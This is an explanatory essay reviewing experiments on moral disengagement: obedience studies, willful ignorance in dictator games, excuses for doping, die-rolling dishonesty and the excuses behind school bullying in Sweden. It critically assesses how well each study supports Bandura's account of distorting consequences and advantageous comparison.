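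Many participants were visibly distressed, which is the best reply to the claim that they did not believe the shocks were real. Milgram described profuse sweating, trembling, stuttering and fits of nervous laughter, which people would be unlikely to show if they were sure it was all an act. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, scholars who later searched Milgram's archives concluded that participants were more distressed than he had suggested, and less thoroughly debriefed.

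Doliński and Grzyb dealt with the problem of separate experiments by randomly assigning 160 people to four seating arrangements. According to SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, 57 of 80 participants obeyed fully when the learner was in the same room, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was elsewhere. That is 71 percent against 88 percent. The experimenter's presence had the opposite effect, with 69 of 80 obeying when the experimenter was in the room and 59 of 80 when he was not. (These two pairs of figures should have the same total but differ by one, so one of the counts must be slightly wrong.)

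The retest makes it much more likely that a learner's presence reduces obedience. But for ethical reasons the researchers stopped everyone at 150 volts, the tenth of Milgram's 30 switches, so the retest cannot show what happens at the dangerous end of the scale. According to Doliński and Grzyb, people are torn between hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter, and they tend to spare whoever is nearer. People could feel this conflict even if they judged the learner's pain accurately.

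Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's participants obeyed. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) reviews several explanations. One is that people dreaded a face-to-face confrontation with the experimenter. An average of 11 percent went to the end in versions where they could stop without a confrontation, compared with 55 percent in versions where they could not. Another is that participants identified with science and willingly helped advance it. The paper cites evidence against this second explanation from a study in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test.

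The 2025 paper defends Milgram's explanation that people acting under an authority no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. Its experiment gave this idea some support. When participants first taught the learner the material, and so might feel partly responsible for the mistakes, 9 of 40 refused to continue to 150 volts, compared with 4 of the 40 who only tested and punished the learner. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experimenter had to prompt the first group more often.

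In Bandura's terms, Milgram's explanation is displacement of responsibility, and none of these explanations requires anyone to play down the harm. The participants' distress also makes it doubtful that moral disengagement explains their obedience. If excuses had removed their guilt, they should have become calmer as they went on, but many seem to have continued while feeling terrible about it.

### Watching someone else give the shocks

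Bandura also cited Harvey Tilker's 1970 article to argue that even a strong sense of responsibility does little to restrain aggressors who cannot see the harm they inflict. But the participants in Tilker's research watched someone else give the shocks, as Tilker described in *Socially Responsible Behavior as a Function of Observer Responsibility and Victim Feedback*, the 1967 thesis with the same title as the article.

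Tilker's 45 participants were male first-year students at Michigan State University. Actors played the teacher and the learner, and a rigged draw always made the participant the observer. The shocks went up to 375 volts. The participant could end the experiment by calling in the experimenter from the next room, switching off the machine, physically stopping the teacher or walking out.

Tilker told some students that they were responsible for the learner's well-being, told others that the teacher was, and left the matter open for the rest. Some of the students could neither see nor hear the learner. Others heard his protests, and a third group also watched through a one-way mirror as he struggled. Each combination of conditions had five students, and the table gives the number who stopped the shocks.

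| What the student saw and heard | Teacher responsible | Responsibility unclear | Student responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither saw nor heard the learner | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Heard the learner | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Saw and heard the learner | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All five students who were responsible and could both see and hear the learner intervened, on average at about 250 volts. Across the rows, the number who intervened rises from 1 of 15 to 4 of 15 and then 8 of 15. The evidence for Bandura's point about responsibility is thinner, as it comes from ten responsible students who couldn't see the learner, two of whom intervened. Among students who only heard him, more intervened when the teacher was responsible than when they were, which is hard to explain except as chance in very small groups.

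The students who neither saw nor heard the learner had little reason to intervene. They heard the teacher call out rising voltages, but they also saw the learner's answers keep lighting up on a panel, and the experimenter had assured everyone that the shocks could do no permanent damage. From this, a student could reasonably, though mistakenly, conclude that the learner was all right.

Tilker's interviews with the students afterwards give some idea of why those who knew about the suffering failed to act. Of the 30 who had heard the learner, 23 described themselves as nervous, tense, scared or worried. One said that if the people there were crazy enough to hurt the learner, he didn't know what they might do to him. Most of those who did nothing after being told that the teacher was responsible said they had expected the teacher to deal with it. These students gave fear and someone else's responsibility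 as their reasons, and did not generally claim that the learner was unharmed.

### Choosing not to know

Milgram and Tilker decided what their participants could see. People can also choose not to look, as the arms dealer Frank Terpil did. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), the economists Dana, Weber and Kuang studied that choice with a simple game.

One player chooses between two options, A and B, which determine how much money that player and a stranger receive. The game has two versions.

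| Option | Version 1: chooser, stranger | Version 2: chooser, stranger |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
| B | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, players chose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. Option A always gave the player a dollar more than option B. In version 1 it also left the stranger with $4 less, while in version 2 it was better for both. When players knew they were in version 1, 14 of 19 (74 percent) gave up the dollar and made the fair choice, B. Another group was told only that the two versions were equally likely, and could click a free button to find out which one they were playing. Of these 32 players, 14 did not click. Only 6 of the 16 who were playing version 1 (38 percent) chose B.

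Not knowing makes a good excuse because a player who hasn't clicked can truthfully say that A and B are equally good for the stranger on average. Either one gives the stranger $1 or $5 with equal probability, an average of $3, so the player may as well take the extra dollar. But a player who clicks and then chooses whatever is best for the stranger will always give the stranger $5 and receive $5.50 on average. Compared with that, choosing A without looking earns the player 50 cents more and the stranger $2 less, on average. A player who doesn't look has no false belief about either option, but has avoided the information that would make the selfish choice uncomfortable.

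*Ignorance by choice* (2023), a later meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, found the same pattern in a much larger set of games, with 6,531 participants in total. On average, 40 percent of people avoided information they could easily have had, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the researchers gave people the information. If the people who looked chose as they would have when given the information, the whole drop came from the 40 percent who didn't look. Their rate of generous choices must then have fallen by about 39 percentage points (15.6 ÷ 0.40).

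Some people who don't press the button may be inattentive or in a hurry rather than looking for an excuse, and others don't care what the stranger gets. But people who don't care would choose selfishly whether or not they knew, so their indifference cannot explain why generosity falls when people can choose not to know. Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to look were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who received the information automatically. This suggests that the second group included reluctant givers, who give when they know the facts but would rather not know them.

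These games are the best evidence that people use ignorance to behave more selfishly, because the researchers controlled the information and the players chose whether to see it. Ignoring harm is part of distortion of consequences, so the finding supports that part of Bandura's account. It provides less support for the parts about minimising or disputing harm, because a person must face some evidence of harm before doing either. The harm in these games is also mild. A stranger who gets $1 instead of $5 loses part of a windfall, which is much less serious than the harm from electrocution or the sale of napalm. The games also don't show whether ignorance reduced the guilt players would otherwise have felt.

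### What people do once they know

If distance and ignorance make harm easier, telling people about the harm may help, but people who learn what they have done may also look for another excuse. Tillman, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, tested this second possibility with 182 American business students, who read a story in which they were the main character. On the night before an important exam, a drunk friend called Pat phones to ask for a lift home from a party. Most of the students read that they told Pat to drive home slowly and went back to sleep. A comparison group read that they went out and fetched Pat.

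The students who had stayed in bed explained in their own words why they had let Pat drive, and rated their guilt and shame. Each then learned that the police had arrested Pat, that Pat had hit a telephone pole, or that Pat had hit a minivan and badly injured a family of four. Finally, they rated their guilt and shame again and answered questions about what they would tell Pat.

Only 10 (7 percent) of the reasons students gave before learning the outcome played down the consequences. One student wrote that Pat was only driving a short distance. This number is surprisingly low, because the story suggested this excuse by having students think "It's only a mile away". Most of the reasons (61 percent) presented staying in bed as acceptable, usually because of the exam. Tillman and colleagues counted these as moral disengagement, but a student might sincerely believe that the exam was a good reason.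 Dahl and Waltzer made the same objection to Bandura's theory as a whole.

Learning about a crash increased guilt slightly. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 2.89 to 3.10 after the collision with the pole and from 2.93 to 3.09 after the collision with the minivan. It hardly changed after the arrest. A worse outcome did not produce significantly more guilt. This is odd if people respond to the harm itself, but a few lines of fiction may not be very upsetting.

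Students who felt more shame agreed more with statements that minimised or reinterpreted what they had done. At the same level of shame, those who felt more guilt agreed with them less. Tillman and colleagues concluded that people disengage again to cope with shame after learning the consequences, while guilt makes them more willing to accept fault. The results fit this conclusion but don't establish that the news prompted the excuses. The students answered the questions about excuses only once, after the news, and the comparison group didn't answer them at all. Students prone to shame might have given the same answers before the news. Those who had accepted more excuses on Bandura's 32-statement questionnaire before reading the story also minimised more afterwards (correlation 0.39).

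The statements about excuses also have problems. One suggested reminding Pat that "your actions did not hurt anyone", which was true for students who had read about the arrest, because their version stated that nobody was hurt. Another suggested pointing out that Pat's actions could have been worse, which is an advantageous comparison. Both statements counted towards the same score, so the score doesn't separate the two excuses. All the statements were about what to say to Pat, and a person can offer a friend an excuse without believing it.

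Gray and Wegner (2010) give better evidence that being close to suffering can lead people to blame the victim. Their participants listened to a staged torture session. Some heard it as if on the radio, while others met the victim briefly and then listened from the next room, like a member of the prison staff. When the victim seemed to be in more pain, those next door judged her guiltier, while the radio listeners judged her more innocent. In Milgram's series, closeness protected the victim. The results may differ because Milgram's teachers could end the shocks by refusing to continue, while listeners next door could more easily change their opinion of the victim than stop the torture.

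Blaming or belittling a victim doesn't necessarily remove the wish to make amends. In *Justification and compensation*, 136 women students either watched the experimenter's accomplice receive what looked like painful shocks or were in a comparison group. Those who had watched the suffering compensated the victim more when given the chance, even if they had already criticized her personality. Researchers therefore cannot assume that someone who makes an excuse has stopped feeling guilty.

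### Hidden harm and distorted harm

Harm is hidden from people when they lack evidence of it, and they distort it when they have evidence but believe the harm is smaller than the evidence suggests. For example, a cashier might steal £20 that the owner then has to replace. If the cashier never hears about this, the harm is hidden. If the cashier watches the owner replace the money and still thinks "it's nothing to them", the cashier has distorted the harm. The cashier may feel equally untroubled and may steal again in either case, so counting thefts won't show whether the harm was hidden or distorted.

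To find distortion, researchers have to give people the same evidence and measure how much harm they believe they have done. *Dissonance, Aggression, and Evaluation of Pain* (Brock and Buss, 1962) came close to this. Participants rated how painful electric shocks were, gave shocks to another person, and then rated the pain again. People who had been free to refuse tended to lower their ratings, compared with people who had little choice. The shocks had not become weaker, so it is reasonable to call the change a distortion. But because the change came after the act, it is clearer evidence that people ease their consciences than that an excuse makes the harm possible.

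The role of choice in that result also suggests why Milgram's laboratory was a poor place to look for distortion. People who give shocks on orders can hold the experimenter responsible, so they have less need to believe that the shocks don't hurt. Distortion should be more common among people who act on their own initiative and have nobody else to blame.

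## Experiments that give people the excuse before they choose

Athletes who take banned drugs often act on their own initiative, so doping should be a good place to look for people who play down harm. Earlier studies of doping had combined the different excuses into a single score, so nobody knew whether some mattered more than others. *The effects of moral disengagement mechanisms on doping likelihood* (Ring and Hurst, 2019) reports a University of Birmingham experiment in which athletes read imaginary situations with excuses written into them and said how likely they would be to dope in each.

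### Athletes and a banned substance

Ring and Hurst recruited 467 athletes through British sports clubs. Nearly half had competed at national or international level. In an online questionnaire, the athletes imagined that they were due to compete in an important event and seriously considering a banned performance-enhancing substance. They rated how likely they would be to use it in 42 situations, six for each of six mechanisms and six neutral ones. Ring and Hurst left out dehumanisation and attribution of blame, which seemed to have little to do with doping. After each set of situations, the athletes imagined that they had used the substance and rated how guilty they would feel.

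The situations for distortion of consequences included "using it won't hurt anyone else" and a reminder that the losing athletes would have other chances to win. Those for advantageous comparison described doping as less harmful than tobacco and alcohol, or less serious than injuring an opponent. The neutral situations involved, for example, no pressure to perform or no financial benefit.

The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. A few differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

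| Situations | Likelihood of doping | Rise over neutral | Expected guilt | Fall from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.13 | – | 6.36 | – |
| Diffusion of responsibility | 2.45 | 1.32 | 5.83 | 0.53 |
| Displacement of responsibility | 2.22 | 1.09 | 6.11 | 0.24 |
| Moral justification | 2.00 | 0.87 | 6.09 | 0.27 |
| Distortion of consequences | 1.80 | 0.68 | 6.12 | 0.24 |
| Advantageous comparison | 1.75 | 0.63 | 6.21 | 0.15 |
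| Euphemistic labelling | 1.56 | 0.44 | 6.30 | 0.05 |

All six kinds of excuse raised the likelihood of doping, and all except euphemism significantly lowered expected guilt. Distortion and comparison raised the likelihood by about the same amount, but comparison lowered expected guilt less.

Researchers often compare effects by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. On this measure, estimated from the published confidence intervals, doping likelihood rose by about 0.6 standard deviations for distortion, 0.5 for comparison, and nearly 0.9 for each of the two responsibility excuses. Guilt fell less, by about 0.26 for distortion and 0.17 for comparison.

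The averages were also low. A rating of 1 meant "not at all likely", so an average of 1.80 is still close to a refusal. It could mean that most athletes moved up one point, or that a fifth of them answered 5 while everyone else stayed at 1, and the difference would matter to anyone trying to prevent doping.

Bandura ranked the mechanisms that work on the conduct itself (moral justification, comparison and euphemism) as the most powerful. In this experiment, comparison and euphemism were the weakest of all six mechanisms, and moral justification was the only one of the three that did better than distortion. This fits the suspicion that Bandura's argument about high moral purposes applies to justification but not to comparison. The responsibility excuses may have done best because the situations included other people who could share the blame, such as a coach who encouraged doping or team-mates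 who all used the substance.

### How much of the effect went through guilt

Ring and Hurst also tested Bandura's claim that excuses work by removing expected guilt. They estimated how much of each rise in doping likelihood was statistically associated with the fall in guilt. For distortion it was 0.04 of the 0.68 points, or about 6 percent, and for comparison 0.03 of the 0.63 points, or about 5 percent. Even for diffusion of responsibility, where guilt fell most, the share was only 13 percent.

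Ring and Hurst took these results as confirmation of the theory. Guilt did change in the direction Bandura predicted, but most of the effect must have come through something other than guilt. They suggested that excuses might also make athletes worry less about other people's disapproval.

The true share could be larger than these estimates because most guilt ratings were near the top of the scale, which cannot distinguish athletes who would feel terrible from those who would feel even worse. The share could also be smaller, because the athletes rated their guilt after rating their likelihood of doping. Those who had just admitted that they might dope could have lowered their guilt ratings to match.

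Athletes with stronger moral traits responded less to the excuses. For each trait, the table compares the average rise across all six mechanisms for athletes one standard deviation below and above the mean.

| Trait | Rise in doping likelihood when the trait is low | Rise when it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency (taking responsibility for one's own behaviour) | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| Personal moral standards | 1.05 | 0.62 |
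| Concern over moral mistakes | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Moral values | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moral identity (how central being moral is to one's self-image) | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The effect was significant for every trait except moral identity. Ring and Hurst called it large for moral agency and medium for personal standards, but the table shows almost no difference between the two. The labels differ because athletes' moral agency scores varied less, so each point on that scale made a larger difference. Athletes who scored high on any of the traits still rated doping more likely when they had an excuse. Ring and Hurst did not analyse the mechanisms separately here, so the traits may not protect equally against distortion and comparison.

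### When the excuse changes the facts

Athletes who become more willing to dope when told that "using it won't hurt anyone else" may not be making an excuse. The questionnaire presented the lack of harm as a fact, and it is reasonable to object less to a harmless act than to a harmful one. These athletes had no evidence of harm to ignore, so their answers do not show distortion.

Several situations also concerned the athlete's own health. One described the substance's side effects as "overblown by the media", and another described its risks as exaggerated. Athletes might be more willing to take a safer drug because they don't want to get ill, which has nothing to do with guilt about cheating. Ring and Hurst acknowledged that these situations resemble ordinary perceptions of risk. Two of the comparison situations have the same problem, since they described the substance as safer than other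 drugs or less harmful than tobacco and alcohol. Another compared doping to using the best equipment, which is something acceptable rather than something worse.

Ring and Hurst admitted that some of the neutral situations also removed the motive to dope. In one, the substance would bring no performance benefit, and few athletes would risk a ban for a drug that doesn't work. The rise over the neutral situations therefore combines the effect of the excuse with the effect of having a reason to dope. Comparisons between excuses avoid this problem, but some excuses supply a motive of their own. "My competitors use the substance" is an example, because an athlete whose competitors are all doping may lose by staying clean.

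Two academics and six college athletes rated the situations beforehand, and every situation used in the experiment closely matched the definition of its mechanism. Athletes would therefore probably recognise the excuses, but the ratings don't separate the excuses from the facts that came with them.

A better experiment would give everyone the same facts about the harm but offer the excuse to only some participants. This is fairly easy with advantageous comparison. Every cashier could learn that the owner will have to replace a missing £20, and half could also learn that the manager steals thousands. The manager's thefts don't change the owner's £20 loss, but they might suggest that the shop rarely catches thieves, so the researcher would have to rule that out as the reason for any difference between the groups.

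Distortion is harder to isolate because the excuse is itself a claim about the harm. The researcher could show every cashier that the owner had to replace the money, then have a colleague tell half of them that the owner would never notice. If those cashiers came to believe the theft did less harm, despite the evidence, and then stole more, the experiment would have shown distortion. Vignettes about school bullying that vary the situation should likewise give every participant the same evidence of harm.

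The doping experiment has other limits. The athletes only said what they thought they would do, and Ring and Hurst did not ask whether they had doped before. They also told the athletes the study's aims and had each one rate all seven sets of situations, so many could probably guess that the excuses were supposed to make a difference. Anonymity should have made it easier to admit to temptation, but it wouldn't stop athletes from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

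### Worse acts that people did not commit

A government may answer criticism by naming a worse offender. A person may also compare what they did with something worse they could have done. Effron, Miller and Monin (2012), in *Inventing racist roads not taken*, tested whether thinking of these worse alternatives makes people more willing to act badly afterwards, and whether people exaggerate the alternatives when they need them.

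In the first part of the research, White participants made a decision that either did or did not have a racist alternative. For example, a participant might accuse a guilty-looking White suspect when an innocent Black suspect was also available. Those who had passed up a racist alternative felt they had more evidence of their own virtue, and in another experiment such participants went on to express less racial sensitivity. But they were taking credit for avoiding something they had little reason to do, since the evidence pointed to the White suspect.

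*…I took the road most comfortably travelled by…* (2013), a blog account of the experiments, describes the second part, which concerned memory. Participants first chose whether to accuse black or white suspects, and all the black suspects were likely to be innocent. They then rated statements about race and crime. Some were blatantly racist and so easy to reject, some were ambiguous, and others did not mention race. Finally, participants recalled how often they could have accused a black suspect but had accused a white one instead.

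People who had just considered the ambiguous statements remembered more of these opportunities, including some that had not existed. In a related experiment, participants judged suspects whose race was unclear from their photographs. Those who had to write an essay that might make them look racist later remembered the suspects they had cleared as blacker than people who had written about teenagers did.

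People in these experiments seem to have invented the comparison because they needed it. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, a 2024 review, similarly notes that White undergraduates exaggerated these opportunities when they expected to appear racist in the future. The order matters because Bandura's theory needs the excuse to come before the act. But people can expect to look bad without expecting to feel guilty. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral self-licensing*, a review of research on how good deeds can free people to behave badly, listed as an open question whether people do this mainly for an audience or also to reassure themselves.

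In Bandura's examples, the comparison excuses the act being compared, but in these experiments it excuses a later act. A cashier who followed this pattern would remember leaving a full till untouched on Monday and feel entitled to take £20 on Tuesday. Merritt and colleagues described two ways this could work. Monday's restraint might balance out Tuesday's theft, like credit in an account, or it might serve as a credential that makes Tuesday's act look less like something a thief would do. Only the credential changes how the person sees the later act, so it is closer to moral disengagement.

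Expressing less racial sensitivity isn't necessarily wrong. Medical Xpress' *Rewriting personal history by inventing racist roads not taken* (2012) raised the concern that the effect might let people express real prejudice, but also the hope that it might help them talk frankly about race without fear of seeming prejudiced. A preference for white job applicants would be a clearer harm. Effron's dissertation, *The immoral road not taken* (2011), reported that passing up a racist alternative led only people who already had relatively prejudiced attitudes to favour hiring white candidates.

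The dissertation also measured behavior. Participants who reflected on unhealthier things they could have eaten then ate more of an unhealthy food, but only if they did not usually restrain their eating. Effron, Monin and Miller (2013), in *The unhealthy road not taken*, likewise found that dieters who thought about worse options had weaker intentions to pursue their weight-loss goals. Breaking a diet harms nobody else, so these experiments are better evidence about self-control than about cruelty or theft. An effect that appears only in part of a sample is also more likely to be a fluke. Many online studies have failed to replicate the broader finding that good deeds license bad ones.

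### A better roll that did not count

Economists usually measure lying by paying people for what they report and giving them complete privacy. *Justified ethicality* (Shalvi, Dana and colleagues, 2011) used this method to test an excuse without changing the facts. Participants rolled a die under a cup with a small hole, so that only they could see the result, and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some rolled the die once. Others rolled it three times, supposedly to check that it was fair, but had to report only the first roll.

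The extra rolls did not change what an honest person should report. Someone who rolled a two first and a six third should still report the two. But that person can tell themselves that they really did roll a six, so reporting it may feel like less of a lie than inventing one. This resembles Bandura's advantageous comparison in that it makes the lie look smaller without hiding that it breaks the rules. It differs in that the other roll is a better-paying result rather than a worse act.

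Only the participant knew the roll, so the researchers could detect lying only across a group. If everyone reports honestly, each number should appear in about 17 percent of reports, and the average should be 3.5. If everyone reports the highest of three rolls, a six should appear in 42 percent of reports (1 − (5/6)³) and a one in only 1 of 216, with an average of about 4.96. Reports from people who rolled once looked roughly honest, while reports from people who rolled three times resembled the highest-of-three pattern. Further experiments showed that people judged a lie less unethical when it had this kind of justification.

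Participants who honestly mixed up their rolls would report too low as often as too high, leaving the average at 3.5. A later experiment by Shalvi's group tested for mistakes more directly. Participants reported which die appeared closest to a target on a screen, and some were paid for higher numbers. PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* explains that others were paid for accuracy, which let the researchers check for ordinary errors. In *Justifications Shape Ethical Blind Spots*, Pittarello, Leib and colleagues argued that ambiguity draws people's attention towards the die that would earn them more. If so, some people may misreport without deciding to lie, and have no guilt to excuse.

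### Repeating the die experiment

Bassarak, Leib and colleagues (2017), in *What Provides Justification for Cheating*, repeated the three-roll procedure with 181 German students, who could earn up to €6 from their report. All the students made the first roll themselves. One group also made the other two rolls, a second saw another student's rolls of the participant's own die, and a third saw another student's rolls of somebody else's die. The groups' average reports were 4.35, 4.23 and 4.43, which did not differ significantly, so seeing a better number was apparently enough of an excuse to report it, whoever had rolled it.

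Those averages are a little more than halfway from honest reporting to always reporting the highest roll, so some students clearly lied. But Bassarak and colleagues had no group that rolled only once, so their experiment found lying again without showing that the extra rolls caused it. They cite better evidence for that cause, a 2016 study by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond that found more cheating among people told to test the die than among people who were not.

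The German students had also completed the eight-statement workplace scale by Moore and colleagues at least a day earlier. Their composite scores were almost unrelated to the numbers they reported (a correlation of 0.05). Bassarak and colleagues suggested that students didn't need to be good at making excuses when the experiment gave them one. That is plausible, and would help explain why propensity doesn't always predict process. However, the scale's alpha was only 0.65 in this sample, and a single report depends heavily on luck. An honest student who rolls a six can't be distinguished from one who lies about rolling a six, which makes any correlation with lying harder to detect.

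Bassarak and colleagues also asked the students what they thought the study was about. Those who guessed correctly reported about the same numbers as everyone else (correlation −0.04). This makes it less likely that students lied to please the researchers, a possibility harder to rule out in the doping experiment.

*Effects of Observed Counterfactual on Prosocial Lying* (Oda, Kato and Hiraishi, 2018) used an electronic die that secretly sent each roll to a tablet, so the researchers could tell exactly who lied. Japanese students rolled the die three times and reported the first roll, with higher reports earning more money for a charity that supported sick children. Only 7 of the 133 participants in the main comparison reported a number higher than their first roll. All seven had first rolled a three or lower, and six of them reported a number that had come up on a later roll.

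Three of those six reported the highest number they had seen, and the other three reported a smaller one. The seventh rolled three twos and reported a five. These cases fit the idea that people prefer a lie with some basis in what they saw, although seven people are too few to establish it. Oda and colleagues suspected that the large, unfamiliar die had made participants wary, which might explain why so few lied. They also had no group that rolled only once, so it is unclear whether the later rolls prompted the lies or only supplied numbers to people who would have lied anyway.

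## Bullying in Swedish schools

A pupil who bullies a classmate has to face the victim again the next day, unlike a student who lies about a die roll to take a few euros from a research budget. Researchers usually define bullying as repeated aggression towards someone less powerful. According to *Moral disengagement and bullying* (2023), a Swedish study of boys and girls at two ages, most pupils, including most of those who bully, understand that bullying is wrong. Pupils who bully may therefore need an excuse they can keep using for weeks or months.

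Much of the evidence on individual excuses comes from Sweden, where Robert Thornberg of Linköping University and his colleagues have written questionnaires specifically about bullying, whereas Bandura's 1996 statements also covered theft, vandalism and drugs. Unlike most others in this field, the Swedish researchers usually score each mechanism separately or in small groups.

### What the pooled studies measured

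Two meta-analyses show that pupils who accept more excuses also behave more aggressively. *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth* (Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel, 2014) combined 27 samples with 17,776 participants aged 8 to 18 and found an average correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. *A meta‐analysis of the relationship between moral disengagement and bullying roles* (Killer, Bussey and colleagues, 2019) combined 47 samples with 43,809 participants and found an average correlation of 0.31 with bullying. Moral disengagement therefore accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in aggression and 10 percent of the variation in bullying.

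The true figures may be somewhat lower, because Gini and colleagues found larger correlations in studies that measured excuses and aggression by the same method, usually by asking the same child about both. Killer and colleagues also found that pupils who accepted more excuses were slightly less likely to defend victims (−0.11) and slightly more likely to be victims themselves (0.08).

Most of the studies behind these averages used a composite score, so the averages don't show what either excuse does by itself. *Moral disengagement in youth* (Luo and Bussey, 2023) reviewed more studies, 157 with 118,501 participants, but a bigger sample doesn't solve this problem if researchers recorded only the composite score.

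Researchers can try to separate the mechanisms by putting them all into one regression model, which estimates how well each one predicts bullying when the others are held constant. Thornberg and Jungert (2014), in *School bullying and the mechanisms of moral disengagement*, did this with 372 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 14. Only moral justification and victim attribution were significantly related to bullying. Bjärehed, Thornberg and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement and Their Associations With Indirect Bullying, Direct Bullying*, found the same two predictors among 317 pupils. Neither distortion of consequences nor advantageous comparison predicted bullying separately from the other mechanisms in either study.

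By contrast, Romera and colleagues (2021) found that distortion was related to bullying among Spanish pupils even when the model included the other groups of mechanisms, although the group containing comparison, justification and euphemism was most strongly related to it. All these researchers measured excuses and bullying at about the same time, so their results cannot show which came first.

### Four imagined situations

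If moral disengagement is a process, the same pupil should make different excuses in different circumstances. *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* (Thornberg, Daremark and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 706 pupils aged 10 to 20 from 20 Swedish schools. Each pupil read four short stories and imagined being a popular, powerful person who was teasing someone weaker.

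In one story a whole group did the teasing, and in another an audience laughed. In a third the victim had been mean to the pupil's friend, and in the last the victim was someone the pupil liked, who was kind to everyone. After each story, pupils rated two statements for each of the eight mechanisms from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). About half the pupils, chosen at random, read the stories in reverse order, so that tiredness or practice would not consistently favour one story.

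The last column of the table gives partial eta squared as a percentage. This is the share of the variation in answers that the change of story explains, after removing differences in how much pupils agree with excuses overall.

| Mechanism | Group teases | Audience laughs | Mean victim | Likable victim | Share explained by the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantageous comparison | 2.08 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 1.98 | 7% |
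| Distortion of consequences | 1.86 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.94 | 4% |
| Victim blame | 1.53 | 1.56 | 3.47 | 1.38 | 45% |
| Moral justification | 1.53 | 1.61 | 2.72 | 1.45 | 28% |
| Euphemistic labelling | 2.08 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.24 | 2% |
| Displacement of responsibility | 2.34 | 2.38 | 2.30 | 2.10 | 2% |
| Diffusion of responsibility | 2.14 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 6% |
| Dehumanisation | 1.46 | 1.48 | 1.64 | 1.30 | 4% |

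(The 2 percent for displacement is probably a misprint, since the test result published beside it implies about 5 percent.)

Pupils accepted comparison and distortion most readily when the victim had been mean. In that story, agreement was higher than the average for the other three stories by about 0.4 points for comparison and 0.3 for distortion, but by 2 points for blaming the victim. Even then, the averages for comparison and distortion were well below 4, the middle of the scale, so most pupils rejected these excuses.

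Thornberg and colleagues had made no prediction about either excuse. Afterwards, they suggested that bullying someone who deserves it looks acceptable next to bullying an innocent person, which would explain why comparison rose. For distortion, they suggested that pupils feel less empathy for a mean victim and so disregard the victim's suffering. But disregarding suffering is different from thinking it is slight. A pupil who wants revenge may not care about the victim's suffering, or may even be pleased by it, without playing it down. Revenge that did no harm would have little point, which may be why distortion rose so much less than blame.

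When the victim was mean, euphemism was less popular than when an audience laughed or the victim was likable. The two responsibility excuses were more popular than when the victim was likable, but no more popular than when a group teased or an audience laughed. Agreement therefore changed selectively, which Bandura's theory predicts but a fixed readiness to accept excuses would not explain.

The four stories differed in who was present and what the victim was like, so the last column is not good evidence that comparison and distortion hardly depend on the situation. To test distortion, the stories would have needed to vary how clearly the victim was suffering, for instance by having the victim cry in one and shrug in another. Another pupil could have done something worse in one of the stories to test comparison. Victim blame had an advantage because one story gave pupils a reason to blame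 the victim. The doping experiment had a similar problem, because some of its excuses came with facts that would change a reasonable person's mind.

The stories also cannot show whether any excuse leads to bullying. Every pupil imagined being the one who teased, whether or not they had done it, and the researchers did not measure guilt. Some pupils may have answered as they thought a bully would. Only 42 percent of the pupils in the chosen classes took part, mostly because parents did not consent, and girls were overrepresented.

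### Excuses in autumn, bullying in spring

Researchers have to question the same pupils more than once to find out whether excuses come before bullying. In *Mechanisms of moral disengagement as predictors of direct and indirect bullying perpetration*, Sjögren, Thornberg and colleagues (2026) surveyed 471 Swedish pupils, most of them aged 11 or 12, in November or December and again in February or March of the same school year.

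Both times, pupils reported how often in the past three months they had done certain things to someone weaker or less popular. The researchers never used the word "bullying", which might have discouraged pupils from admitting to it. Direct bullying included hitting, restraining and name-calling, while indirect bullying included spreading false rumours. The first questionnaire also measured seven kinds of excuse, counting dehumanisation and blame as a single kind called victim attribution.

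The regression models predicted later bullying from the seven excuses, earlier bullying of the same kind, and gender. They also allowed for the tendency of pupils in the same class to be alike. A standardised effect of 0.10 for an excuse means that, if two pupils match on everything else in the model, the one who scores a standard deviation higher on that excuse is predicted to score 0.10 standard deviations higher on later bullying.

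| Mechanism | Correlation with later indirect bullying | Correlation with later direct bullying | Standardised effect, indirect | Standardised effect, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantageous comparison | 0.15 | 0.18 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Distortion of consequences | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Moral justification | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Displacement of responsibility | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
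| Victim attribution | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.10 | Significant for girls only |
| Euphemistic labelling | 0.20 | 0.22 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Diffusion of responsibility | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | Not significant |

When analyzed separately, pointing to worse acts and playing down harm were each associated with more bullying a few months later. In the full model, which accounted for the other variables, pointing to worse acts did not predict bullying, and playing down harm predicted less of it.

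The result for comparison is weak evidence because it rests on one statement. The researchers planned to use two, but a technical fault removed the one that compared weekly teasing with daily hitting and kicking. Random error in a one-statement score may have hidden a real effect. Even so, the remaining statement correlated with later bullying about as strongly as the longer distortion score did.

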